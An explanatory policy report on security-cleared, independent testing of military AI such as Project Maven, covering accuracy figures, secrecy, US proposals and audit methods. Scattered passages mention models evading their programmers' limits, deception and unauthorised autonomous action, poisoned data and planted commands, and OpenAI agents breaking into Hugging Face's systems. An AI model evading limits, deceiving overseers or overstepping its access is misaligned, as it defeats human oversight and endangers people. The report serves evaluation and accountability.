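# Independent evaluation of military AI by people with security clearances

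## Why outsiders cannot check military AI, and what a cleared evaluation is

Armed forces now use AI to search imagery, suggest targets, plan strikes and manage supplies. The people who buy, build or use these systems do most of the testing, and secrecy rules keep most of the results from everyone else. In a cleared evaluation, people with the necessary clearance and access test or review a classified system, providing a second opinion without making the secrets public. Most proposals also require these people to be independent of the buyer, the builder and the user, which is harder to arrange. The evidence on whether independent cleared evaluation can work is mostly American, and much of it comes from older fields such as nuclear weapons and counterterrorism surveillance.

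### The Maven accuracy figures

Project Maven is the best-known military AI programme in the United States. The Defense Department set it up in 2017 to help analysts get through a backlog of drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses the name for two things. One is a family of computer-vision models that find and label objects, such as vehicles, in drone and satellite imagery. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts those labels on a map beside other intelligence, lets a user pick a target and compare the weapons within reach, and passes on the order to strike. The platform also contains language models, initially Anthropic's Claude. All US combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations) use the platform, and it is spreading into logistics and budgeting,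 according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

The last public accuracy figures for Maven, from 2024, show that the software made correct identifications about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. War on the Rocks, a defence policy outlet, still called these the most recent public test data after the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

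Both numbers come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report by the journalist Katrina Manson, and later accounts of it differ slightly. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, reports that soldiers working with various kinds of imagery correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven is closer to 60 percent and drops to 30 percent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to "objects" instead of tanks and adds that the training data leaned towards deserts. War on the Rocks also refers to objects, and attributes both scores to the same evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that helped develop the platform. Neither of the 2024 accounts says that the scores came from the same evaluations, so the soldiers and the software may not have looked at the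 same images.

The figures therefore measured recognition of military objects, possibly only tanks, in images. None of these accounts gives the number of images, the version of the model, the time that the soldiers had or the number of false alarms. If 60 percent means that the model picks out 60 tanks in every 100, the score would be the same whether it also marked five lorries as tanks or five hundred. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's later book on the programme, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that figure comes from the programme's first years and cannot sensibly be combined with the 60 percent score.

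The scores for the vision models also don't measure the platform as a whole. Analysts are supposed to check the labels before anyone acts on them, so a 40 percent miss rate in the software does not mean that 40 percent of strikes go wrong. It is also unknown how much the checking helps. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The figures also predate Claude's deployment on classified networks, which Palantir announced in November 2024.

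The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. In its first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after one month, and War on the Rocks gives the same total for 38 days. Neither account gives the share of these strikes that began with a Maven detection. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported in April that the department and Palantir had declined to comment on how the system had performed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, which may well be right, but readers cannot check it.

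Figures about speed are much easier to find. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the platform's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding as the pace rose. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If the error rate stays constant, five times as many targets means five times as many mistakes, but the public does not know the error rate.

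The software has probably improved since 2024. CSIS says its performance has risen dramatically "by all accounts", and computer vision can change a lot in two years. But the CSIS explainer gives no new accuracy figure and relies partly on unpublished Palantir documentation. The closest thing to a frank official verdict also dates from 2024, when Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the system a "C" at a conference covered by AFCEA, a defence electronics association.

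### What secrecy keeps out, and how

Journalists have not got much further by asking. Kraus notes that Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is also secret. It describes one strike that Manson's book has since tied to the programme. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third lost an arm. The survivor said that they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Checking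 whether the algorithm contributed to a mistake would require that review, the footage and the model's output.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A test report that lists the conditions in which a targeting system fails also shows an enemy how to hide from it. The 30 percent score in snow, which is useful to voters, would also help an enemy tank commander plan a winter move. The department may classify too much, but the case for cleared evaluation does not depend on that.

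American officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A special access programme further restricts access to information about a particular weapon or operation. The information keeps its classification level, but only people on an approved list can see it, under stricter rules than the level alone would require.

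A security clearance is a government decision that a person may receive secrets up to a stated level. Before the person can see a particular secret, whoever controls it must also decide that they need it for their work, a requirement called need-to-know. People cannot apply for a clearance on their own; an agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them. The body being tested may therefore be able to stop a test by declining to sponsor the tester, or by deciding that a tester who already has a clearance has no need to know.

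Maven has these rules built in. Probasco writes that the platform restricts data and changes its interface according to the user's role and clearance, which helped NATO members join an exercise in 2023. An evaluator whose clearance is too low could, in good faith, test a more limited version of the system than the one American targeters use.

### Who sees the test results now

The programme office, which manages a system's purchase and development, is the first to see a military AI system. In the Air Force, it also writes the master plan for testing, including the thresholds the system has to meet, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental tests then check whether the system meets its technical specifications and the contract. Operational tests, which are meant to be independent, check whether the kind of people who will use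 the system can do their job with it under realistic conditions. The study found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. Its example was Maven, whose capabilities the Air Force had added to systems already in the field, outside the usual acquisition route.

The 18th Airborne Corps made testing part of development. Developers, soldiers and testers met on a 90-day cycle for a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which served as the operational tests. Probasco recounts how soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it quickly. An outside tester who visited once a year would probably have missed the problem. But the people judging the system had also shaped it and wanted it.

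Contractors also see a good deal, and they produce some of the evidence. War on the Rocks reports that the department relies on benchmarks supplied by vendors and has no independent benchmarking infrastructure. Inside the department, the same office now owns the Maven Smart System and houses the people who would have to find fault with it. In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered the system moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office, where a unit has in practice taken on assurance, the work of establishing that the department's AI is reliable and lawful.

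The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is the department's statutory test office and is independent of the programme offices, though Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff roughly in half in May 2025. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has a public edition, but the public text can omit much of what the office finds. For missile defence, DOT&E promised additional information and recommendations in a separate classified assessment. The defence committees of Congress can read such classified reports, but they depend on what the department sends them and do not run tests. Two committee members, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, have asked Hegseth to justify classifying weapons reports that used to be public, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

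Everyone else, including academic researchers, reporters, and the survivor of the 2019 strike, must rely on what the department chooses to release. Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, opened his interview with Manson by asking how these systems work, "or do they work at all", and told listeners that the government would not tell them.

### What counts as a cleared evaluation

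A cleared evaluation needs people with the right clearance, a determination that they need the information, and actual access to the system or its records. The evaluators can either run the system themselves (a test) or examine other people's tests (a review). DOT&E already does this, and a panel of cleared professors could too if it had access.

Clearance and independence are separate properties, and conflating them muddles the debate. A programme office's own testers have clearances but are not independent. A university laboratory can independently test the commercial version of Claude, but without clearances it learns little about Maven. War on the Rocks cites a public benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. That is a reason to worry, but the benchmark tests what models recall from training, whereas a model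 inside Maven works on detections and documents that users supply, and an analyst reads the output. The model could make far fewer errors there, or it could do worse in ways that short factual questions would not reveal.

Government testing of AI also covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a commercial model could do for an attacker, such as helping a criminal break into a hospital's network. The second is how a system behaves in military use: whether it recognises a tank in the snow, whether an enemy can fool it, and whether it stays within its instructions. Anthropic's products raise both questions. Its Mythos model is very good at finding flaws in computer code, an ability a hostile user might exploit. Claude generated and ranked targets inside Maven, and testing whether Mythos could help hackers would not show how Claude behaves in that role.

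*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives that the White House issued in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June, mainly about attackers, has the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit them for review before release. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June that governs AI in national security, is about the government's own use. It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI systems across the national security agencies.

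Klare reads the pair as a turn towards caution. War on the Rocks is more critical of the memorandum, because it names no office to do the assurance work, provides no money for it, and expects new models in service within about a month. Both readings fit the memorandum, which orders testing without settling who will do it.

The two questions also involve different secrets. When evaluators ask what a model could do for an attacker, the model is a commercial product that its maker can give them, and the sensitive part is their own knowledge of weapons and hacking methods. When they ask how a system behaves in military use, the system, its data and the conditions in which soldiers use it are all secret, so the evaluators have to go to the system.

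Tests of military AI should check whether a system stays within its instructions, which gets too little attention from people who think of testing as a matter of accuracy. Klare lists cases of advanced models getting around their programmers' limits as one of the developments that changed the administration's mind. In a targeting system, those limits would include the no-strike zones around schools and hospitals and the rule that a person approves each strike. A model could recognise every tank correctly and still break these limits.

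### Six parts of independence

Independence means freedom from the body being evaluated. It has separate parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others, or have any of them to a limited degree.

- Selection: who chooses the evaluator. A programme office or a vendor that makes the choice can choose someone gentle.
- Funding: who pays, and whether they can stop paying after a bad report. A duty to test with no budget attached, as in NSPM-11, leaves the evaluator looking for a patron.
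- Access: what the evaluator can see and touch. The useful minimum is the system as soldiers use it, with real data, records of past failures, and the operators themselves. A demonstration is much less than that.
- Method: who writes the tests and sets the pass mark. At present this is often the programme office, with benchmarks from the vendor.
- Publication: who decides what people without a clearance may read, and whether the evaluator can object. Here a publishable summary matters, meaning an unclassified account of the classified work that officials have cleared for release.
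- Removal: who can dismiss the evaluator, on what grounds and how quickly. Withdrawing a clearance has the same effect as dismissal, and so does cutting the staff.

These parts can conflict, especially access and publication. The more evaluators see of a secret system, the more the department stands to lose from what they write. Probasco's team attended a development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed the soldiers, officials and contractors involved. Its report describes in detail how the corps built Maven but omits specifics of the system itself because they were not "appropriate to publish".

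## The proposals, from the 2021 commission to the bills of 2026

Since 2021, a congressional commission, the White House, a senator and several policy researchers have called for more testing of military AI. Most would leave the testing to the agencies that buy and use the systems. The commission proposed outside testers, but only for AI that could affect Americans, which leaves out most targeting.

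### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on AI and national security, and the commission published its final report in March 2021. One chapter covers whether AI systems work well enough to rely on, and it leaves the testing of military systems to the Defense Department. The report mentions outside testers in a separate chapter on civil liberties.

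NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* takes the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which requires stronger evidence for a system the more someone depends on it. The commission thought that agencies did not have enough of this evidence. They had carried over their methods of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system works and does what it is meant to do, from older equipment. They also had no common measures of whether an AI system would perform as intended.

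AI is harder to test than most equipment. An image classifier may work well up to some limit and fail badly beyond it, and that limit is hard to predict. Unlike a howitzer, which stays more or less the same after it passes a test, a model can change as its data change or as it interacts with other models.

The commission therefore wanted the department to test continuously, give more of its offices the tools to do so, and build or update physical and simulated test ranges for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, would supply standards and performance measures and keep them current. The commission also wanted agencies to document how developers had trained and tested a model, and which changes in its use would require retesting. With such a rule, the department might have found Maven's weakness in snow early, since the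 system's training images were skewed towards deserts. A companion document, NSCAI's *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), recommends practices for agencies to adopt.

The chapter gives outside experts only an advisory role. The commission proposed a standing body in the National AI Initiative Office, part of the White House, with experts in law, ethics and ways of attacking AI systems. The body would advise agencies "as needed", which probably means when an agency asks. The summary calls for "aggressive stress testing" but does not mention dedicated red teams. It also calls for audits and for a review mechanism covering the riskiest systems, without specifying who the reviewers would be.

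The commission also found that agencies and their overseers reported trouble seeing what their AI systems were doing, and that vendors wanted the government to say more clearly what a system had to record. Missing records would hinder any evaluator, because someone investigating a mistaken strike can't examine logs the system wasn't designed to keep.

The commission went further in its chapter on civil liberties, summarised in NSCAI's *Upholding Democratic Values*. The chapter covers the AI that intelligence, border and law enforcement agencies use to collect and analyse information about people. The commission recommended third-party testing centres for national-security AI that could affect US persons (roughly, citizens and permanent residents), according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). It also wanted key agencies, including the FBI, to produce risk assessments of their AI.

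The restriction to US persons excludes most battlefield uses of AI from the proposal. A centre of this kind could test software that screens travellers at an American airport, but it would probably have had no authority over the Maven model used in the 2019 Baghdadi raid. The summary doesn't explain the limit, which presumably follows from the chapter's subject, Americans' privacy and civil rights. But a centre with cleared staff and secure computers could test targeting systems too, and the reason for wanting an outside tester applies at least as strongly to them.

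The same chapter includes a role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US board with access to classified counterterrorism programmes. *Key Commission on AI Recommends Privacy and Civil Liberties Protections* (2021), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the commission wanted to strengthen the board's ability to oversee and advise on the use of AI in counterterrorism. The board would review the use of AI rather than test it, and would cover military AI only in military counterterrorism.

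In the intelligence chapter of a January 2021 draft of its report, NSCAI warned that the chapter's recommendations would not work without substantial reform of security clearances. It wanted faster investigations at Top Secret level and above, and for intelligence agencies to accept one another's clearances. The aim was to recruit scientists, but an evaluator from a university would go through the same clearance process.

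For arms control, the draft also asked the Defense and Energy departments to develop ways of showing another country that an AI weapon works as intended without revealing sensitive operational details. A weapon might, for example, produce records of its operation that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check. If such methods worked between rival countries, they should also work between the Defense Department and a domestic evaluator, who could then check a system's behaviour while seeing less secret information. The commission said the technology did not exist, and called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

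### What became of the recommendations

The testing recommendations seem to have been at best half fulfilled. Two years after the report, the National Academies found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. In 2026 War on the Rocks described the department as still relying on vendors' benchmarks. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to plan an AI test range and write standard test methods, which would have been less urgent if the commission's versions had already been in place.

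NIST got a larger role for a time. Under the Biden administration, developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced commercial models to it for testing. This testing did not cover classified military systems.

Later proposals from policy researchers have often tried to improve the department's own testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the department has pilot programmes for benchmarking but still relies on tests that vendors run or officials improvise. The memo proposes tests led by the department and built around particular missions. The department would standardise safety thresholds during procurement, keep its benchmarks in a shared repository, deliberately attack systems before deploying them, and continue measuring them after purchase. It would also measure how well people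 and AI perform together, a measurement that is missing for Maven.

This would address the problem of vendors evaluating their own products, but not the customer's interest in a good result. The memo would have the Chief Digital and AI Office coordinate the work. That office now owns the Maven Smart System, so it would be setting standards for its own product.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend. A steerable system's internal behaviour can be shaped towards a set of objectives, and a controllable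 system can be monitored and corrected.

An evaluator could build tests on these definitions. Maven's poor score in snow would count against its robustness. A test of controllability might measure how often analysts catch a wrong recommendation before it becomes a strike order. But the memorandum doesn't set the scores a system must reach to pass.

The memorandum directs the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard TEVV methods. They had 120 days to submit the methods to two White House officials, the president's science and technology adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before any publication. The NSA specialises in electronic espionage and in protecting government networks, so its methods may well be better at testing for tampering and leaks than for errors such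 as failing to detect a tank. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also both belong to the community that will use the systems.

The memorandum set a 90-day deadline for a roadmap to give the agencies enough computing power, not for the test range itself. The roadmap "should include" a test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum doesn't specify who would run the range or who could book time on it. If only programme offices could use it, their tests would improve but would still not be independent.

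The clearest route for outsiders is the AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of experts from outside government who would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". The director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, leads the effort to set it up. The order does not mention testing or specify whether members would hold clearances in advance, who would pay them, or whether they could publish anything. The pool could supply cleared evaluators at short notice, which would be valuable because clearances can take a long time, but it could equally supply engineers to help agencies install chatbots. Agencies decide when they need help, so a programme office that doesn't want a tester doesn't have to request one.

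The memorandum also encourages joint red-team exercises with AI companies, as part of an effort to help them protect their models from theft and copying. These exercises could find serious weaknesses, but they are more a security partnership than an outside check, because the companies would be helping to test models they built.

The memorandum's largest gap is that it gives no office the job of testing systems that the office did not buy itself. It requires every agency to test and two intelligence bodies to write methods, but it mentions neither DOT&E nor CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Responsibility stays with commanders, directors and heads of agencies. A decent argument for this is that a commander who answers for a strike has a strong reason to care whether the software works. But a commander can't rerun a vendor's benchmark in the middle of a war, and has to rely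 on tests that someone else did earlier.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is largely a response to the department's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It could also help evaluators, because a vendor could not quietly replace the version they had tested. The government could still replace it, however, and the memorandum pushes agencies to adopt new models quickly.

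The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, including for a testing arrangement. An agency could therefore keep testing a model it no longer relies on.

All the memorandum's deadlines have now passed. The 90-day deadline, for the computing roadmap, a governance policy, a classified annex and an update of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, was 3 September 2026. The 120-day deadline, for the test methods and the reserve, was 3 October. The public cannot easily tell how much the agencies delivered. The annex is classified, officials have to publish the test methods only "where appropriate", and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the roadmap. For the reserve, the agencies only had to "initiate efforts", which a first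 meeting would arguably satisfy.

### Two readings of the memorandum

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, presents differing views of the memo from two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the government depends on technology it cannot build and is now creating the means to check it. In his account, testing moves in-house from voluntary arrangements with NIST, and contracts will require assurance.

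Nguyen is right that a contract gives the government more power over a vendor than a voluntary arrangement does. But he gives the memorandum too much credit when he lists "independent evaluation and benchmarking" among what the agencies are building. The memorandum orders test methods, a plan for a range and a search for talent, but the word "independent" does not appear in it. He advises Congress to put the assurance measures into the coming defence and intelligence legislation and to fund independent evaluation.

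Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, finds more continuity with the Biden memorandum than the White House admits. He likes the emphasis on human responsibility but questions whether anyone will trust this administration to apply it, since accountability inside the chain of command works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He asks Congress to keep watching and does not propose an outside tester. His argument still points towards one, because a test that officials run and report themselves will do little to settle the worry that they won't follow their own rules.

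### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* as S. 4656 on 2 June 2026, three days before the president signed NSPM-11. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill goes into much more detail than the memorandum about what has to happen before the military uses an AI system, and would write those steps into law.

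Section 3 creates a class of "high-consequence" applications. The class covers AI that supports lethal targeting, "including intelligence fusion or target recommendation", which is the kind of work Maven is used for. It also covers autonomous weapons, certain cyber operations, AI connected with nuclear launch, and the analysis of individual Americans. The Defense Secretary can add others.

No application in this class could go into operational use until a senior official had determined in writing that it met eight requirements. The Secretary would choose the official, who would have to rank at least as high as an Under Secretary of Defense or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The decision would be traceable to a particular person, but the approval clause does not exclude an Under Secretary whose own organisation bought or built the system.

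The first requirement is realistic developmental and operational testing under expected conditions, including against an adversary "where feasible". The others include a legal review, a record of known limitations and failure modes, procedures for overriding the system, and monitoring once it is in service. The system would also have to keep logs good enough for an investigation, which addresses the commission's 2021 complaint and may be the most useful requirement for future evaluators. All eight requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", which gives the approving official considerable discretion.

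Under the bill, the approving official must ensure that "the Department has completed" the testing. The clause does not specify which office should do it or require the testers to be independent of the programme. DOT&E might test a large weapon, and the programme office might test a software update. The department could also hire an outside laboratory, as it can now, but the bill would not require it to.

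Congress would receive more information than it does now. Both Armed Services Committees would get notice 15 days before the first operational use of a category of high-consequence application. The notice would include a summary of the testing, the safeguards and limitations, and the people accountable. In extraordinary circumstances, the Secretary could send the notice as late as 48 hours after the first use. The department would also brief the committees each year.

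The summary's quality would depend on the department, which would write it. The notice provision does not give the committees the test report or a right to have someone else repeat the test. A member of Congress who read that a system had "performed satisfactorily in varied weather" would not know whether it had received a score like Maven's in snow.

Section 5 would add evidence from the companies that supply the department with frontier models, meaning the large general-purpose ones that the Secretary designates. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model, the poisoning of its data or an attempt by a foreign adversary to access the model. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour that they had not disclosed before, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised autonomous action. The department would then have seven days to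 notify the committees.

These reports would show evaluators where to look. They would depend on a company's willingness to tell its customer about problems with its own product, though a legal duty with a deadline should help. The bill lists the offices that must receive a copy, including the Chief Digital and AI Office, the NSA's AI Security Center and US Cyber Command. It does not list DOT&E, though the Secretary could add it. The omission seems odd, because a test office could do more with a report of deceptive behaviour than a contracting officer could.

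The bill is strictest on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Section 6 would ban them with a few exceptions, such as operator-supervised defence of a base against a missile attack. The Secretary would have to certify that the department had rigorously tested any excepted system, including against likely enemy countermeasures. The congressional defence committees would get the certification and a test summary 30 days before the system entered service.

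For any other autonomous weapon, section 8 would require Congress to pass a joint resolution naming the system, and the authorisation would expire after three years. This would give Congress unusually direct control, but the request that starts the process need not include test results. Its classified annex has to cover military necessity, the limits on use, a legal opinion, the safeguards against escalation and the role of human judgment. Congress could therefore vote on a weapon without having read how often it hits the wrong target. A small amendment could require an independent test report in the annex, which is probably the best place in the bill for that requirement.

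### Who would do the testing

The table groups the proposals by who would run the tests or, where a proposal provides only for review, who would examine them.

| Who would test or review | Proposals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The department or agency that uses the system | NSCAI on military TEVV; Federation of American Scientists; the U.S. Senate bill; the White House memorandum, by default | The tester answers to the buyer or the user |
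| Third-party testing centres | NSCAI, as Davis Wright Tremaine reported | Covers only AI that could affect US persons |
| Outside experts on call | NSCAI's standing advisory body; the White House reserve | Agencies decide when to call them, and neither proposal gives them a duty to test |
| Reviewers who read other people's tests | PCLOB, for counterterrorism; the Armed Services Committees, under the U.S. Senate bill | They depend on what the testers record and pass on |

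Several of these ideas would work better together. The reserve could staff a third-party centre, the centre could work at the test range, and the bill's logging rule would provide logs to examine. None of the proposals gives anyone outside the department the power to choose which military system gets tested and to insist on the test when the programme office objects.

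## How a classified test of an AI system is carried out

Suppose a cleared evaluator could insist on testing a targeting system like Maven. The closest thing to public instructions is the Defense Department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI systems, including those in special access programmes. The manual is thorough about models that learn from labelled examples, such as one that finds tanks in drone footage. It does not yet apply to generative AI, which produces text or images, because test procedures for it are not mature. The manual therefore covers Maven's vision models but not the language models that rank targets. The steps are in roughly the same order for both, but evaluators would have to settle many of the details themselves when testing a language model.

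### Setting up the test

Evaluators begin by recording exactly what they are testing. Maven contains several models, and the manual requires test plans to consider each one and their combined results. For a language model, evaluators also need to record the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request) and the documents the model can search. They need to record the hardware too, because engineers sometimes compress a model to fit a smaller computer, which can change its answers.

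A vendor can make the test results out of date by updating the model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a study of how to investigate AI failures, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn that providers sometimes change a model without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the earlier result. Proving which version produced an answer is still an unsolved problem for investigators who see only inputs and outputs. It should be easier on a computer with no outside connection, since someone has to bring in each update by hand.

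The evaluators also need a precise statement of the permitted use, such as "flags possible armoured vehicles in daylight drone footage for an analyst, who checks each one", because "finds vehicles" is too vague to test. But a requirement can also be too narrow. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that the department could discard a system for missing a narrowly worded target even though it did better than expected.

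The evaluators then need a room and computers that security officials have approved for the classified information involved. Getting approval for a new site can take far longer than the test, so most evaluators would probably borrow space from the programme office or the vendor. The host would then decide when they could work and on which machines.

The manual distinguishes the images that developers use to train and tune a model from two kinds of test set. Developers and testers share one test set so that they measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the other, the independent test set, away from the developers. It has no images in common with the rest of the data, and it must reflect real operations, allow for faulty inputs and include conditions missing from the training data. An independent test set for Maven's early models, for example, would have needed many images with snow.

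The score depends largely on who chooses these images. Under the manual, the programme manager works with the test organisations to set up a "trusted agent", who helps develop and maintain the test data. An outside evaluator should have a say in that appointment or bring some of their own images. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every image, which is hard with real footage. For example, the military and the survivor still disagree about who was in the vehicle that Maven detected during the 2019 Baghdadi raid.

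### How much of the system the evaluators can see

In early 2024, outside auditors of leading commercial models mostly sent in questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this "black-box" access was not enough. A model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a rare input that triggers bad behaviour. They also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed in front of it.

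*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum any audit needs, because they show how the actual system behaves, whatever is inside it. I think both positions are right and compatible, because queries measure how often a system fails, and deeper access helps find and explain the failures that queries miss.

The middle level is usually called "grey-box" access, a term with two meanings. Casper and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of the model's internal calculations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to the records around the model, such as logs, system prompts and the actions it took. The table uses the second meaning because a military user could hand over those records without the vendor's help. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

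| What the evaluators get | Failures they can find | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Wrong labels, invented facts, poor results in snow | The cause of a failure; bad behaviour that only a rare input triggers |
| Logs, system prompts, searchable documents and records of actions | Faulty instructions, corrupted documents, commands that an enemy planted in a document, actions outside the system's limits | Faults inside the model, such as the effects of poisoned training data |
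| Weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and training records | Hidden triggers, gaps in the training data, dangerous abilities that appear after further training | Problems that arise only when soldiers use the system |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. A regulator who sees only the advice can confirm the behaviour but has to infer its cause. The firm using the assistant can search its logs for a corrupted document or a planted command. Only the company that built the model can check whether someone poisoned its training data.

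When the Defense Department uses a commercial language model, it holds the logs, but the vendor may hold the weights and training records. Under the manual, testers seek access to a model's weights and training data through the purchase contract, but the manual does not cover language models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to advanced commercial systems is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to queries. A cleared evaluator could therefore need permission from the department to test the system and from the vendor to test the model inside it.

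Whether evaluators should press for access to a model's internals depends on what they are testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in measuring the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input.

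The same study tested whether auditors could detect lies by four language models. Seeing one layer of a model's internal calculations helped most, and seeing further layers added little. More access did not always help auditors detect kinds of lies they had not seen in training.

None of these systems were military, and the first two experiments used small models that the researchers had built for the purpose. Still, the results suggest a sensible way for evaluators to use their bargaining power. Measuring how often a model misses a tank mostly requires more and better images. Checking whether a vendor has passed on the model's real answers is a better reason to demand access to the model's internals.

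Short testing periods also limit evaluators' access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They put assessments of more than 20 working days at the long end of the range. Evaluators who work on site can also have limited access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could pursue only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.

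Vendors worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting this risk with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and software that lets an evaluator analyse a model without copying it. Classified facilities already work much like this, so fear of leaks is a weaker reason to refuse access there than in an ordinary commercial audit.

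### Running and scoring the trials

The evaluators first run each model alone on the images they withheld. They then test the whole system with the people who will use it, since a good model can still lead to a bad result if the screen doesn't show the model's uncertainty or the operator misreads a label. They use simulators to test situations too rare or dangerous to stage. The manual also requires tests of deliberate interference, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to fool the model.

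Scoring a vision model requires at least two numbers, recall and precision. Recall is the share of real tanks that the model finds, and precision is the share of its "tank" labels that are correct. If a model is shown 100 tanks, finds 60 and also labels 20 lorries as tanks, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. The manual adds response time and how often the system does things nobody asked it to do. Evaluators should write down the pass marks before they see any results, because it is tempting to explain away a disappointing score.

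Language models are harder to score because a summary of ten intelligence reports can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one report that places a school beside the target. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024), from a Virginia Tech project for DOT&E, concluded that testing such models needed more research on measures, data and ways to balance results when a model performs several tasks. For now, evaluators would probably need experts to grade many answers by hand, which is slow, and the experts may disagree.

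### What a clean result proves

Some failures, such as putting a hospital on a target list, are so serious that the evaluators hope to see none. If they see none, they must then use that result to estimate how often the failure could still happen.

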